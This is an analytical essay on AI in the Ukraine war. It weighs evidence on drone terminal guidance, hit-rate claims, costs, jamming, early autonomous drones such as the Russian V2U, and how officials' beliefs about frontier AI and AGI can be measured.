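# Battlefield autonomy in Ukraine and laboratory AI results as evidence for defense officials

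## The two kinds of evidence and how a defense belief can be measured

Since 2022 defense officials have had two bodies of evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). Combat evidence is the record of how AI has performed in the war that began when Russia invaded Ukraine in February of that year. Both armies now put software on cheap attack drones and use other software to search video for targets, and each works hard to make the other's software fail. Laboratory evidence consists of benchmark scores, evaluations and demonstrations, all outside military operations, of the large general-purpose AI models built by a few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

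The same officials saw both the battlefield autonomy in Ukraine and the laboratory results, so it is hard to know which changed their minds, and about what. The drones may have persuaded them that the AI worth having is small, cheap and already at the front, and that the more speculative prospect of human-level machines is a lower priority. Or they may have added drones to their priorities without downgrading anything else. These two responses are hard to tell apart from the outside.

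### What software does in an attack

An attack has five parts: finding a possible target, identifying it, deciding to attack it, steering a weapon to it and striking. The most common weapon for this in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a simple four-rotor aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the average cost at $200 to $1,000 and the usual range at 5 to 15 kilometers in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). These drones are cheap but take a lot of labor to use. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people for one FPV drone to hit one target.

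Software has taken over the five parts unevenly. It already does a fair amount of the finding. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's defense ministry runs a video system that ranks live drone feeds by how much is happening in them, so that analysts don't spend time watching empty fields. People still log most of the events. The tool for identifying is automatic target recognition, software that detects, classifies and tracks objects in sensor data. According to CSIS, its average range in combat is about one kilometer, up from 300 meters, and it can reach two kilometers in good conditions. One ministry team tests its recognition models on pictures outside their training data, showing tanks under camouflage, in bushes or behind anti-drone nets.

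People still make the decision to attack, and the strike itself needs only a fuse. Software can take over some of the steering, which is useful because the radio link between pilot and drone is the weak point. Electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving radio links and satellite navigation, has shaped this war from early on. *New Model Army* (Wagstaff, 2023) reports that the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, a much larger drone that helped Ukraine in the first months, became less useful as Russia improved its air defense and electronic warfare. One answer to jamming is terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a drone to a chosen target over the last few hundred meters to about two kilometers without a link. CSIS credits it with a severalfold rise in hit rates. Another is a fiber-optic cable that unspools behind the drone, for up to 40 or 50 kilometers according to manufacturers.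 The cable involves no AI, so a hit by a drone that uses one is not evidence about AI.

All of this is narrow autonomy, meaning software that performs one bounded function of a weapon or vehicle without continuous human control. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American military, reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that chases a tank after its pilot has picked out that tank is therefore only semi-autonomous, however good its tracking is. A weapon is also semi-autonomous if the operator picks a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator picks a whole class, such as every tank of a given model. Most new autonomous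 weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones are exempt from that review.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can fly a whole mission by themselves, though the company said in 2023 that they leave the final decision to an operator. Under different orders, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon. An unmanned weapon is also not necessarily autonomous, although Ukrainian sources often use the words interchangeably. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

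### Frontier models and AGI

The software on an FPV drone and the software in a frontier laboratory are both called AI and share some mathematics, but they have little else in common. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its builders train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and it runs in data centers. The same model can write computer code, summarize intelligence reports and answer questions about chemistry. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ, and US defense law uses the term without defining it. An official can think AGI is distant or unlikely and still be concerned about it and want to prepare.

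Unlike the frontier laboratories, Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets and run them on modules usually smaller than a bar of soap. CSIS reports that several specialized models proved much more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model. That is a real finding about narrow software in combat, but it is weak evidence about AGI in either direction. It gives no reason to think that general models will fail to arrive, or that they will not matter to a military when they do. High benchmark scores, meanwhile, do not show how a model would perform amid jamming, decoys and bad weather.

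The two kinds of software come closest to overlapping in the command post. Bondar and Mande argue that a program that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones should itself count as a weapon system. Frontier models are already used for related work. The Pentagon has had Anthropic's tools on its classified networks for purposes including operations against Iran, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV in June 2026.

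### Two timelines

| Date | Combat side | Laboratory side |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine | |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the public |
| March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger general-purpose model |
| September 2023 | Kyiv approves the Saker Scout, a drone that can detect camouflaged targets, as Wagstaff reported | |
| September 2024 | | OpenAI releases o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering |
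| February 2025 | Russia deploys the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous, according to Just Security | |
| June 2025 | In Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones that can keep flying after losing their pilots' signal strike airfields deep inside Russia | |
| 2026 | The Pentagon announces an Autonomous Warfare Command (September) | New tests measure how well frontier models can break into computer systems |

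ChatGPT appeared nine months after the invasion, so nearly everything officials have said about AI since then has at least two possible causes. This makes it hard to trace their opinions to a source. Some official interest in AI predates ChatGPT. In April 2022, a senior Pentagon official said the department was already using machine learning to analyze data from the war and learn about Russian tactics, as reported in Defense One's *AI Is Already Learning from Russia's War in Ukraine, DOD Says* (2022).

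### Four measures of what officials believe

Nobody can observe a belief directly. Officials do leave behind public statements, budgets, new organizations, and rules or doctrine, but each of these can mislead.

Statements are the most plentiful and the easiest to make. In 2023 Mara Karlin, then the Pentagon's acting under secretary for policy, told reporters that the war in Ukraine was an "extraordinary laboratory." DefenseScoop's headline, *Ukraine is ‘extraordinary laboratory’ for military AI, senior DOD official says*, applied the phrase to AI, but Karlin was describing a laboratory for understanding the changing character of war, with drones and AI as one part of it. She added that the war was probably "the case study" on AI and that it had pushed a real culture change.

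So the remark is good evidence of attention and some evidence that habits inside the Pentagon were shifting. It is not evidence of a changed belief about AGI, which the remarks DefenseScoop printed don't mention. The shift in habits has a second possible cause, since Karlin also praised the Pentagon's new Chief Digital and AI Office for helping staff see what AI could do for them day to day.

Counting words like "superintelligence" does not help much in measuring what defense officials believe about AI. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command on September 30, 2026, he credited "superintelligence", along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, for the spread of low-cost precision weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A word count would record this as a statement about superintelligence,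 but he was talking about drones. An executive order that month had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so he may just have been using the required term. Statements about laboratory AI are as easy to misread. Defense One once ran a headline saying that the Pentagon's AI chief was "scared to death" of ChatGPT, but someone can fear a chatbot without expecting AGI.

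Budgets should be a better guide, since money spent on one thing is not available for another. But the roughly $54 billion the Pentagon sought for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is only a request, which Congress may change. A budget's label can also overstate how much of the money goes to AI. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. If an American drone budget looked anything like this, most of it would pay for airframes, motors and explosives, and it would be weak evidence of anyone's view of AI. For frontier models, budgets may instead understate officials' concern. Private investors pay for most of the development, so a defense ministry could worry a great deal about AGI and spend very little on it.

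An organization can exist on paper long before it does anything. Two weeks after Hegseth's speech, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in a note to clients, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), that the Autonomous Warfare Command "remains a concept". On November 30, the two officials in charge of building it circulated a memo with their deadlines, which a reporter obtained. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports deadlines of January 7, 2027 for proposing a commander to the president and October 1, 2027 for initial operations.

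The command's legal basis is also unsettled. Vincent writes that a new command of this type requires authorization by statute. Greenberg Traurig reads existing law as letting the president create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, though its budget and acquisition powers may still need legislation. Either way, a count of new organizations at the start of December 2026 would have included a command without a permanent commander. Renaming also inflates the count, as when DAWG absorbed an earlier drone program, Replicator, in late 2025.

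Rules and doctrine bind people in a way that speeches do not, but they also change for routine reasons. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, eleven months into the war in Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said one aim was clearer language. Karlin said the department wanted to encourage creative thinking about autonomy within a proper review process. Neither explanation mentions the war. Both may understate the revision, however. The new text exempts from senior review certain supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against equipment rather than people, and one analyst told Breaking Defense that this made armed ground robots easier to develop.

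A more recent example is the unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, which states that the force may need "completely autonomous systems" in future. When asked about the doctrine, the Joint Staff credited a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment, NDTV reported. Its statement did not name the war in Ukraine. The war may have shaped the wargames, but the statement does not establish that.

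Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyberspace capabilities, so officials could become alarmed by a model that breaks into computer networks and still leave the directive unchanged. Anyone who judged their beliefs by this weapons directive alone would miss the area in which frontier models look most like a military problem.

### What would count as a pull away from AGI

The war pulled attention away from AGI if it caused that attention to fall or kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. Attention to drones, however steeply it rises, does not show that either happened. A large defense ministry can hire people for both subjects, and enthusiasm for one kind of AI might make officials more curious about the other.

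An outright fall would be fairly easy to spot from canceled studies, a shrinking budget line or a closed office. Tying it to Ukraine would be harder, because disappointing models, a change of administration or a transfer of the subject to another agency could also cause it.

A shortfall is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the Pentagon would have done if Russia had not invaded. The most direct evidence would be an official who cites the war as the reason for ranking AGI lower, or a decision that visibly moves money or staff from AGI work to drones because of combat results. Comparing militaries that studied the war closely with those that did not would help a little, but they differ in too many other ways. For example, a country under attack has less time for AGI however well its drones perform. A low level of talk about AGI is even weaker evidence, because it may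 have been just as low before the invasion.

If attention to AGI rose over the same years, especially in the offices that talk most about Ukraine, that would be evidence against the idea that the war pulled attention away from AGI. Attention might have risen even faster without the war, but anyone who claims this needs evidence, and the growth of drone programs is not evidence for it.

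## AI terminal guidance on Ukrainian attack drones

The combat evidence for AI looks strongest in terminal guidance. A module that costs $50 to $100 is supposed to turn an FPV drone that usually misses into one that usually hits. The engineering is fairly simple and well described. The hit rates are less well supported, because almost all of them come from interviews, many with people who build or sell the modules.

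### How the pilot hands over the drone

An FPV pilot steers by video radioed from the drone, and that link tends to fail near the target, where the pilot needs it most. Jamming is the main cause. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 meters around a valuable object, and larger, generator-powered ones that cover much wider areas. Janes reports that a Ukrainian deputy minister put the usual working range of Russian tactical jammers at 500 to 1,000 meters.

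Hills and buildings can also block the control signal. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas. As a drone descended toward its target, it could lose the signal from an operator up to 10 kilometers away. Sometimes the pilot flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped inertia would carry it there. Even a working link can be slow. CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 meters.

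With terminal guidance, the drone doesn't need a radio link for this last stretch. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. Its targeting function stays off unless the pilot enters a PIN before each mission, which makes a captured drone less useful to the enemy. The pilot then flies by hand to the target area, watching the normal video feed with an enlarged inset in one corner. The screen also shows the signal-to-noise ratio, and a drop to around zero means someone is jamming. The pilot can respond by switching to a cruise mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming.

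When the drone reaches the target area, the pilot looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The onboard system then flies the drone to the target, continuing on its own if the link to the pilot fails. While the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim with one stick, for instance toward the thinnest armor on a tank.

A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law shows in more detail what the software does between lock and impact. It consists of a camera and a small computer board, costs about $50 to $100, and fits between the rails that normally hold the drone's front camera. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flipped a single switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept correcting the truck's outline as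 it moved.

Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, explained that terminal guidance software compares the camera image with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly toward the match. It does not understand the situation as an operator does. The pilot chooses the target before terminal guidance takes over, although some newer drones also search for targets themselves.

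A third product, from ZIR System, has the most detailed published specifications. It locks on from 1 kilometer away and can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometers. The company says the kit can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h with a precision of roughly 90 centimeters. The VGI-9's stated limit is 80 km/h. Fitting the ZIR kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because each model needs manual adjustment.

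Lock range is probably the most important of these specifications. A module that locks on at 500 meters will defeat a jammer that reaches 300 meters, but if the jammer reaches 1,000 meters, the pilot may lose the video feed before the drone is close enough to lock on.

### Small models on cheap chips

The software has to run on the drone because a drone with no radio link cannot use a server. It also has to keep up with the camera. CSIS notes that real-time recognition means processing 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. A large model could do this only on an expensive chip, which would be destroyed when the drone explodes. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that most attack drones fly one way, so there is no sense in putting anything sophisticated on them.

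CSIS found that small specialized models are more accurate than one comprehensive model, which is a separate argument for using them. The finding comes from the defense ministry's team for analyzing drone video. It may also hold on board a drone, but there the price of the chip would be reason enough to use a small model.

Developers also save money on software by starting from public computer-vision models. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, this spares them some of the slowest and most expensive parts of development. They then retrain the models on classified footage from the war. The footage has to match the drone's job. A reconnaissance drone at high altitude films a tank from a different angle and distance than an FPV drone does, so its footage may be of little use for training an FPV model. The type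 of camera and the sector of the front also make a difference.

The ministry lets companies train algorithms on this footage without handing it over. A company selects the data that suits its drone, trains on government computers, and takes away only the finished algorithm, in encrypted form. ZIR instead trained its target recognition on open-source data, and it uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, for navigation.

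Small models are also quicker to retrain, which matters because camouflage and decoys keep changing. Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian developers first wanted one huge platform to do everything, and only slowly realized that they could train useful models on very small datasets.

This is sensible, but it is also partly a necessity. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Ukraine is short of computing power and of people with AI experience, and cites an expert's view that its AI capabilities are reaching their limits without more investment. A country with more chips and engineers might choose differently, at least for software that isn't destroyed with the drone.

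### The claim that hit rates rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent

In March 2025, CSIS estimated that around 10 to 20 percent of launched drones hit their intended target when flown by hand, compared with 70 to 80 percent of those with autonomous navigation. It added that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. More than a year later, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still cited these figures as proof that AI had already made a measurable difference.

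Nobody has published the measurements behind the hit rates. The CSIS report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, since people in different organizations have no obvious reason to coordinate a falsehood, but some of the interviewees sell the modules. The figures also don't come from a controlled trial, so if the first modules went to good crews or easy sectors, the comparison would overstate the modules' effect.

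The interviewees in the CSIS report cannot have had much experience with this kind of guidance either, and may have been describing a few months of use. When the report came out, Breaking Defense wrote that the guidance had still been unworkable on small, cheap drones 13 months earlier, and that reports of it on the Ukrainian side had begun to appear again only the previous fall.

The figures are also somewhat imprecise. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own ranges imply anything from three and a half times (a rise from 20 to 70 percent) to eight times (from 10 to 80 percent). The same report also gives success rates of 10 to 15 percent for most FPV missions and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. Both can be true, but the estimated benefit of a guidance module depends heavily on which pilots are the baseline.

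In an interview with Schneider for *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of The Economist, gave success rates based on his conversations with Ukrainian FPV operators. He said a highly trained elite unit can reach 70 to 75 percent without AI, while an average pilot might get 15 to 20 percent. For AI-guided drones he gave 80 percent or more. His figures for average pilots and guided drones are close to CSIS's, but his elite pilots do far better than CSIS's highly skilled ones. Both sets of figures come from interviews, so Joshi's support CSIS's but are not really an independent check, and there is no way to tell whether he and CSIS were asking about the same kind of pilot.

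### A record from one drone team

Jajcay, a former officer in the Slovak army, kept statistics on his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025, in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting. In 43 percent of them, the drone hit its intended target and detonated properly. He mentions no AI guidance, so the team was apparently flying by hand. Even with many faulty drones, its hit rate was two to four times CSIS's baseline.

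Differing definitions may explain some of that gap. Jajcay's 43 percent excludes strikes that higher command requested but the team declined because of weather, jamming or a technical fault. Counting those requests lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent, close to the top of the CSIS range. In about another 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed to go off. Counting those as successes would raise the team's rate to about 53 percent.

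CSIS's standard for success is looser than Jajcay's in one respect. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that current guidance gets a drone within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench but may miss the vulnerable part. The VGI-9 may therefore only disable a tank that a good pilot with clear video could have destroyed.

In Jajcay's record, enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. The hit rate for the remaining sorties was about 62 percent, not so far below that of Joshi's elite pilots. If guidance had saved every jammed drone and all of them had hit, the team's overall hit rate would have been 74 percent, in the middle of CSIS's range for AI-guided drones.

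That makes the CSIS figure plausible, but 74 percent is the most the team could have gained from beating enemy jammers. Some drones would have lost their link before the pilot found a target to lock on to, and some of the drones that guidance saved would have carried dud warheads. Guidance might have offset some of these losses by helping pilots who would otherwise have missed. Jajcay writes that even experienced operators routinely missed their targets, and crashed into trees and power lines.

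### Disappointing reports and an official test

But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine-vision drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. He is cited by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting. He said the technology normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones but gave mediocre results on the small drones used along the front line. Those drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognize a target at 500 meters.

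That last complaint is serious, because a drone that can only lock on at, say, 300 meters may already be inside the jamming by then. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line rather than near targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone from the moment of launch. Guidance for the last few hundred meters doesn't help a drone that is jammed before it gets that close. A cruise mode like the VGI-9's might help, if the pilot gets the picture back afterwards.

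The Russians had trouble too. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet attack drone locked on to an armored vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies put more effort into fiber-optic drones, which solve the jamming problem without AI. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither side had yet used AI-powered drones at scale.

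The manufacturer's verdict is hard to reconcile with the CSIS figure of 70 to 80 percent, published only two months earlier. The two probably describe different products. Several companies were selling modules at the time, and the interviews behind the CSIS figure may have disproportionately covered the ones that worked.

The next good evidence came in September 2026, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, which describes a trial of modules from seven companies. (Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's defense technology cluster.) Each drone had to fly 2 kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended them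 for procurement.

These are roughly the things the manufacturer had said a year and a half earlier that the drones could not do. According to the ministry, this is also the first large-scale test under a single scenario, so nobody had run one when CSIS published its figures.

But passing required only two hits out of three, so a pass gives only a rough idea of a module's hit rate. A module that hits half the time would pass half the time, while one that hits 75 percent of the time would pass about 84 percent of the time. Six passes from seven companies is roughly what CSIS's figure would predict, but a result at least this good would still occur almost one time in four if all seven modules hit only 60 percent of the time. The test drones were also larger than most, at more than 10 inches, and the ministry's account mentions no jamming, bad weather or decoys. The test is good evidence that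 several modules can hit a moving vehicle, but weak evidence of how often they do so at the front.

Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point, is also skeptical. Her company's long-range strike drones use image matching to correct their course at the end of a flight, but she told UNN that she would not say this significantly changes how anyone uses drones, since a human should still make the final decision.

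### What a hit costs

The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. Suppose a drone costs $500, about what Jajcay gives for the materiel used in one sortie, and the module costs $75. An average pilot who hits 15 percent of the time spends about $3,330 per hit. With the module and a 75 percent hit rate, a hit costs $575 divided by 0.75, or about $767, which is a saving of more than three-quarters.

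One of Joshi's elite pilots, who hits 72 percent of the time unaided, spends about $694 per hit. With the module, each hit would cost $767 at a 75 percent hit rate and $719 at 80 percent, so the module isn't worth adding on cost alone.

A $75 module raises the price of a $500 drone by 15 percent, so it generally lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than 15 percent relative to the rate without it.

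| Pilot | Hit rate by hand | Cost per hit by hand | Hit rate at which the module breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15% | $3,330 | 17% |
| Jajcay's team | 43% | $1,163 | 49% |
| Elite pilot | 72% | $694 | 83% |

For average pilots, the case for the module hardly depends on the CSIS figure. Even a mediocre module that raised their hit rate from 15 to 25 percent would cut the cost of a hit from $3,330 to $2,300. This may explain why an army would keep buying something that one of its own manufacturers calls raw.

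Jamming can make a module worth buying for good pilots as well. If an elite unit moved to a sector where jammers brought down a third of the drones that would otherwise have hit, its hit rate would fall from 72 to 48 percent and the cost per hit would rise to about $1,040. A module that kept the rate at 75 percent despite the jamming would then be well worth its price. The gain therefore depends on the pilot's skill and how heavy the jamming is, and a single average for the whole front hides differences in both.

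A higher hit rate saves time as well as money. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from a request to a strike in the best conditions. At that pace, each hit takes an average of an hour and 40 minutes at a 15 percent hit rate, compared with 20 minutes at 75 percent. The crew therefore also spends less time where the enemy can find it.

A harder problem with counting hits is that many of them may not have been worth much. Most of the sorties that Jajcay recorded were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already struck. Fewer than 10% of missions were precision strikes that only an FPV drone could have made. A mortar shell and a grenade dropped from a reusable drone each cost less than $100. Neither hits every time, so those prices are not costs per hit, but his point stands. Better guidance makes an FPV drone more likely to hit, but it doesn't make hitting an already wrecked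 vehicle more useful.

### How many drones have it

Bondar told Breaking Defense that the count of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine bought in 2024, about 0.5 percent of that year's output, included only those that definitely used AI guidance. She said the real total might be much higher. She also estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, although the government had published no target.

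Breaking Defense took this to mean a twelvefold increase in killing power, but the arithmetic does not support that. If half of the drones in a fleet of unchanged size become four times as likely to hit, the fleet gets two and a half times as many hits. That would still be an enormous change in a war of attrition. The twelvefold figure is a good example of how a rough estimate grows and comes to sound more certain as people repeat it.

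There is no sign that Ukraine reached the 50 percent, and the figures it has published since then are difficult to use. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number. LB.ua's *Федоров* (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian drones of all kinds had hit more than 800,000 verified targets since January, including 181,000 in May. A tenfold rise could mean an increase from 500 AI-guided hits a month to 5,000, which would be less than 3 percent of the May total, or from 5,000 to 50,000, which would be more than a quarter.

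It also counts hits but not launches, so a tenfold rise could come entirely from buying ten times as many modules, with no change in how well they work. The ministry may well have data that would show whether they work better, because it verifies hits and rewards units with points they can exchange for drones and other equipment. But calculating a hit rate also requires data on misses, which units have less reason to report when they earn points for hits.

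The other official numbers are counts of companies and products. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and soldiers can choose from 46 AI products on the state's online marketplace. The armed forces use more than 70 different systems that strike targets with the help of AI or computer vision. These counts indicate a busy market with many more companies than the handful CSIS profiled. They do not measure what share of drones carry a module, and one popular product could outnumber all the others.

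Officials abroad are more likely to hear a much larger number, that drones accounted for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defense minister, gave this figure in September 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). It covers every kind of drone, including those that a person steers all the way to the target, so most of the strikes may not have involved AI.

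### Night, fog, decoys and towns

A module that steers by camera depends on visibility, and CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that defeat ordinary and even infrared cameras. Jajcay notes that Ukraine is dark for 14 hours a day in winter, and that the few FPV drones with cameras that work at night cost twice as much as the basic model. Wind, rain, snow and fog often kept his team from flying at all.

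This limits how much guidance can help a commander who wants a particular target hit. Jajcay's two success rates imply that between 30 percent and just over half of the strikes his command requested were never launched. If a guidance module had raised the hit rate of the rest to 75 percent and nothing else had changed, the team would have hit 35 to 52 percent of the targets it was asked to hit. The team refused some requests because of jamming, so a module might have allowed a few more flights. It would not have helped with bad weather or with the quarter of drones that had a technical fault before takeoff.

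CSIS says AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also names decoys as one of the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. Decoys pose a slightly different problem for terminal guidance, because a person picks the target. If an inflatable tank fools the pilot, the software will fly to it as accurately as to a real one.

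Pilots would most like to hand control to the AI in towns, where buildings block the radio signal, but the clutter there also confuses sensors and algorithms. CSIS reports that even highly sophisticated ones make mistakes in the dense settlements of eastern Ukraine, as do well-trained operators.

Having a person choose the target helps prevent the most serious mistake, an attack on friendly troops. Bondar told Nover that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but every branch of the military she spoke to said it did not yet trust the technology enough to let it choose targets. She described this as a matter of safety more than of ethics. The high hit rates, whose true values are uncertain, therefore apply to a system in which a human has already chosen the target, the task that software does worst.

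### Thirty minutes of training

Joshi told Schneider that a soldier can reach these hit rates with about 30 minutes of training. He thought this mattered a great deal for Europe, whose shrunken armies have no reserves to replace the soldiers they would lose. CSIS puts the training time at 30 minutes to one day. By comparison, a basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks, according to Jajcay, and its graduates still need practice at the front. Becoming highly proficient can take months.

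The claim is believable if it means that operators can learn the module in 30 minutes. They lock on with one switch. CSIS says in one place that learning the autonomous functions takes less than a day on average, and drone schools teach them alongside manual flying. ZIR's users can learn the basics of targeting in a day and improve with practice.

It is much less believable as the time needed to train an FPV pilot. Someone has to fly the drone for several kilometers before there is anything to lock on to. The drones on Jajcay's team had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions. An FPV drone cannot really hover or fly slowly while its pilot thinks. The skeptical manufacturer of 2025 said crews struggled just to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target.

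The module takes over the last few seconds of flying, which may be the hardest part to teach. According to CSIS, a pilot chasing a vehicle from behind has time to react, but a head-on approach leaves very little, and a vehicle crossing from the side requires constant correction. Software that handles all this could allow someone who would otherwise have failed training to become an adequate pilot.

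Terminal guidance does less to reduce the number of pilots an army needs. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), FPV quadcopters usually need one pilot each, so a shortage of experienced pilots limits how many can fly, however cheap the drones are. A guidance module helps by freeing the pilot a few seconds earlier and reducing the number of sorties needed for each hit. But if a European army bought the modules and budgeted 30 minutes of training, its soldiers could work the switch but could not fly the drone to the target.

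## Drones that search for their own targets: V2U, Hornet and Bumblebee

With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target. In March 2025 CSIS found that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the AI was not good enough. Some drones could navigate or track by themselves, but they typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own.

That finding now looks out of date, at least for Russia. CSIS's later study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukraine launches thousands of American-designed Hornet drones at areas far behind the front, where software looks for vehicles to hit.

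People use "fully autonomous" for several different divisions of control between operator and software. One or the other must choose the area to search, the target within that area, and the aim point, meaning the part of the target to hit. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on which of them chooses the target. An operator who specifies only a class, such as any Russian truck, leaves that choice to the software.

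### Assaults without infantry

Two of the best-known robot operations of the war are weak evidence about any kind of autonomy. Operators remotely steered the ground robots in the assault near Lyptsi in December 2024. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving ones drove back behind Ukrainian lines.

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Russians there surrendered, and Ukraine had no casualties. The Decoder correctly warned that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous", but its evidence was CSIS's account of Lyptsi, which was more than a year old by then and can't show who or what controlled the robots in April. Remote control is still more likely, because CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

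The ground robots involved in the capture completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. That is an impressive amount of work to take off Ukraine's soldiers, but an official abroad who reads the figure as a measure of AI is probably counting many missions in which people controlled the robots remotely.

### The V2U and its missing modem

The V2U is a Russian one-way attack drone. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and that its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who had inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

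The intelligence service published a description of the V2U's components in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service as saying that the drone's main feature is its ability to search for and select targets using AI. Its computer is a Chinese model built around the Jetson Orin, a small module that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for running AI software outside data centers. The drone navigates by comparing its camera feed with photographs of the terrain that its operators load before the flight, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

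That version of the V2U also had a manual mode, in which a pilot could fly it like an FPV drone over a Ukrainian mobile network, using a local SIM card. So when a V2U hit something in the first half of 2025, an outsider could not tell whether software or a pilot had chosen the target.

The hardware doesn't settle this either, because it can't show whether the drone's target-recognition models were well trained. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, reasoned that a camera and a Jetson are enough to run such models, and that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if the models were well trained.

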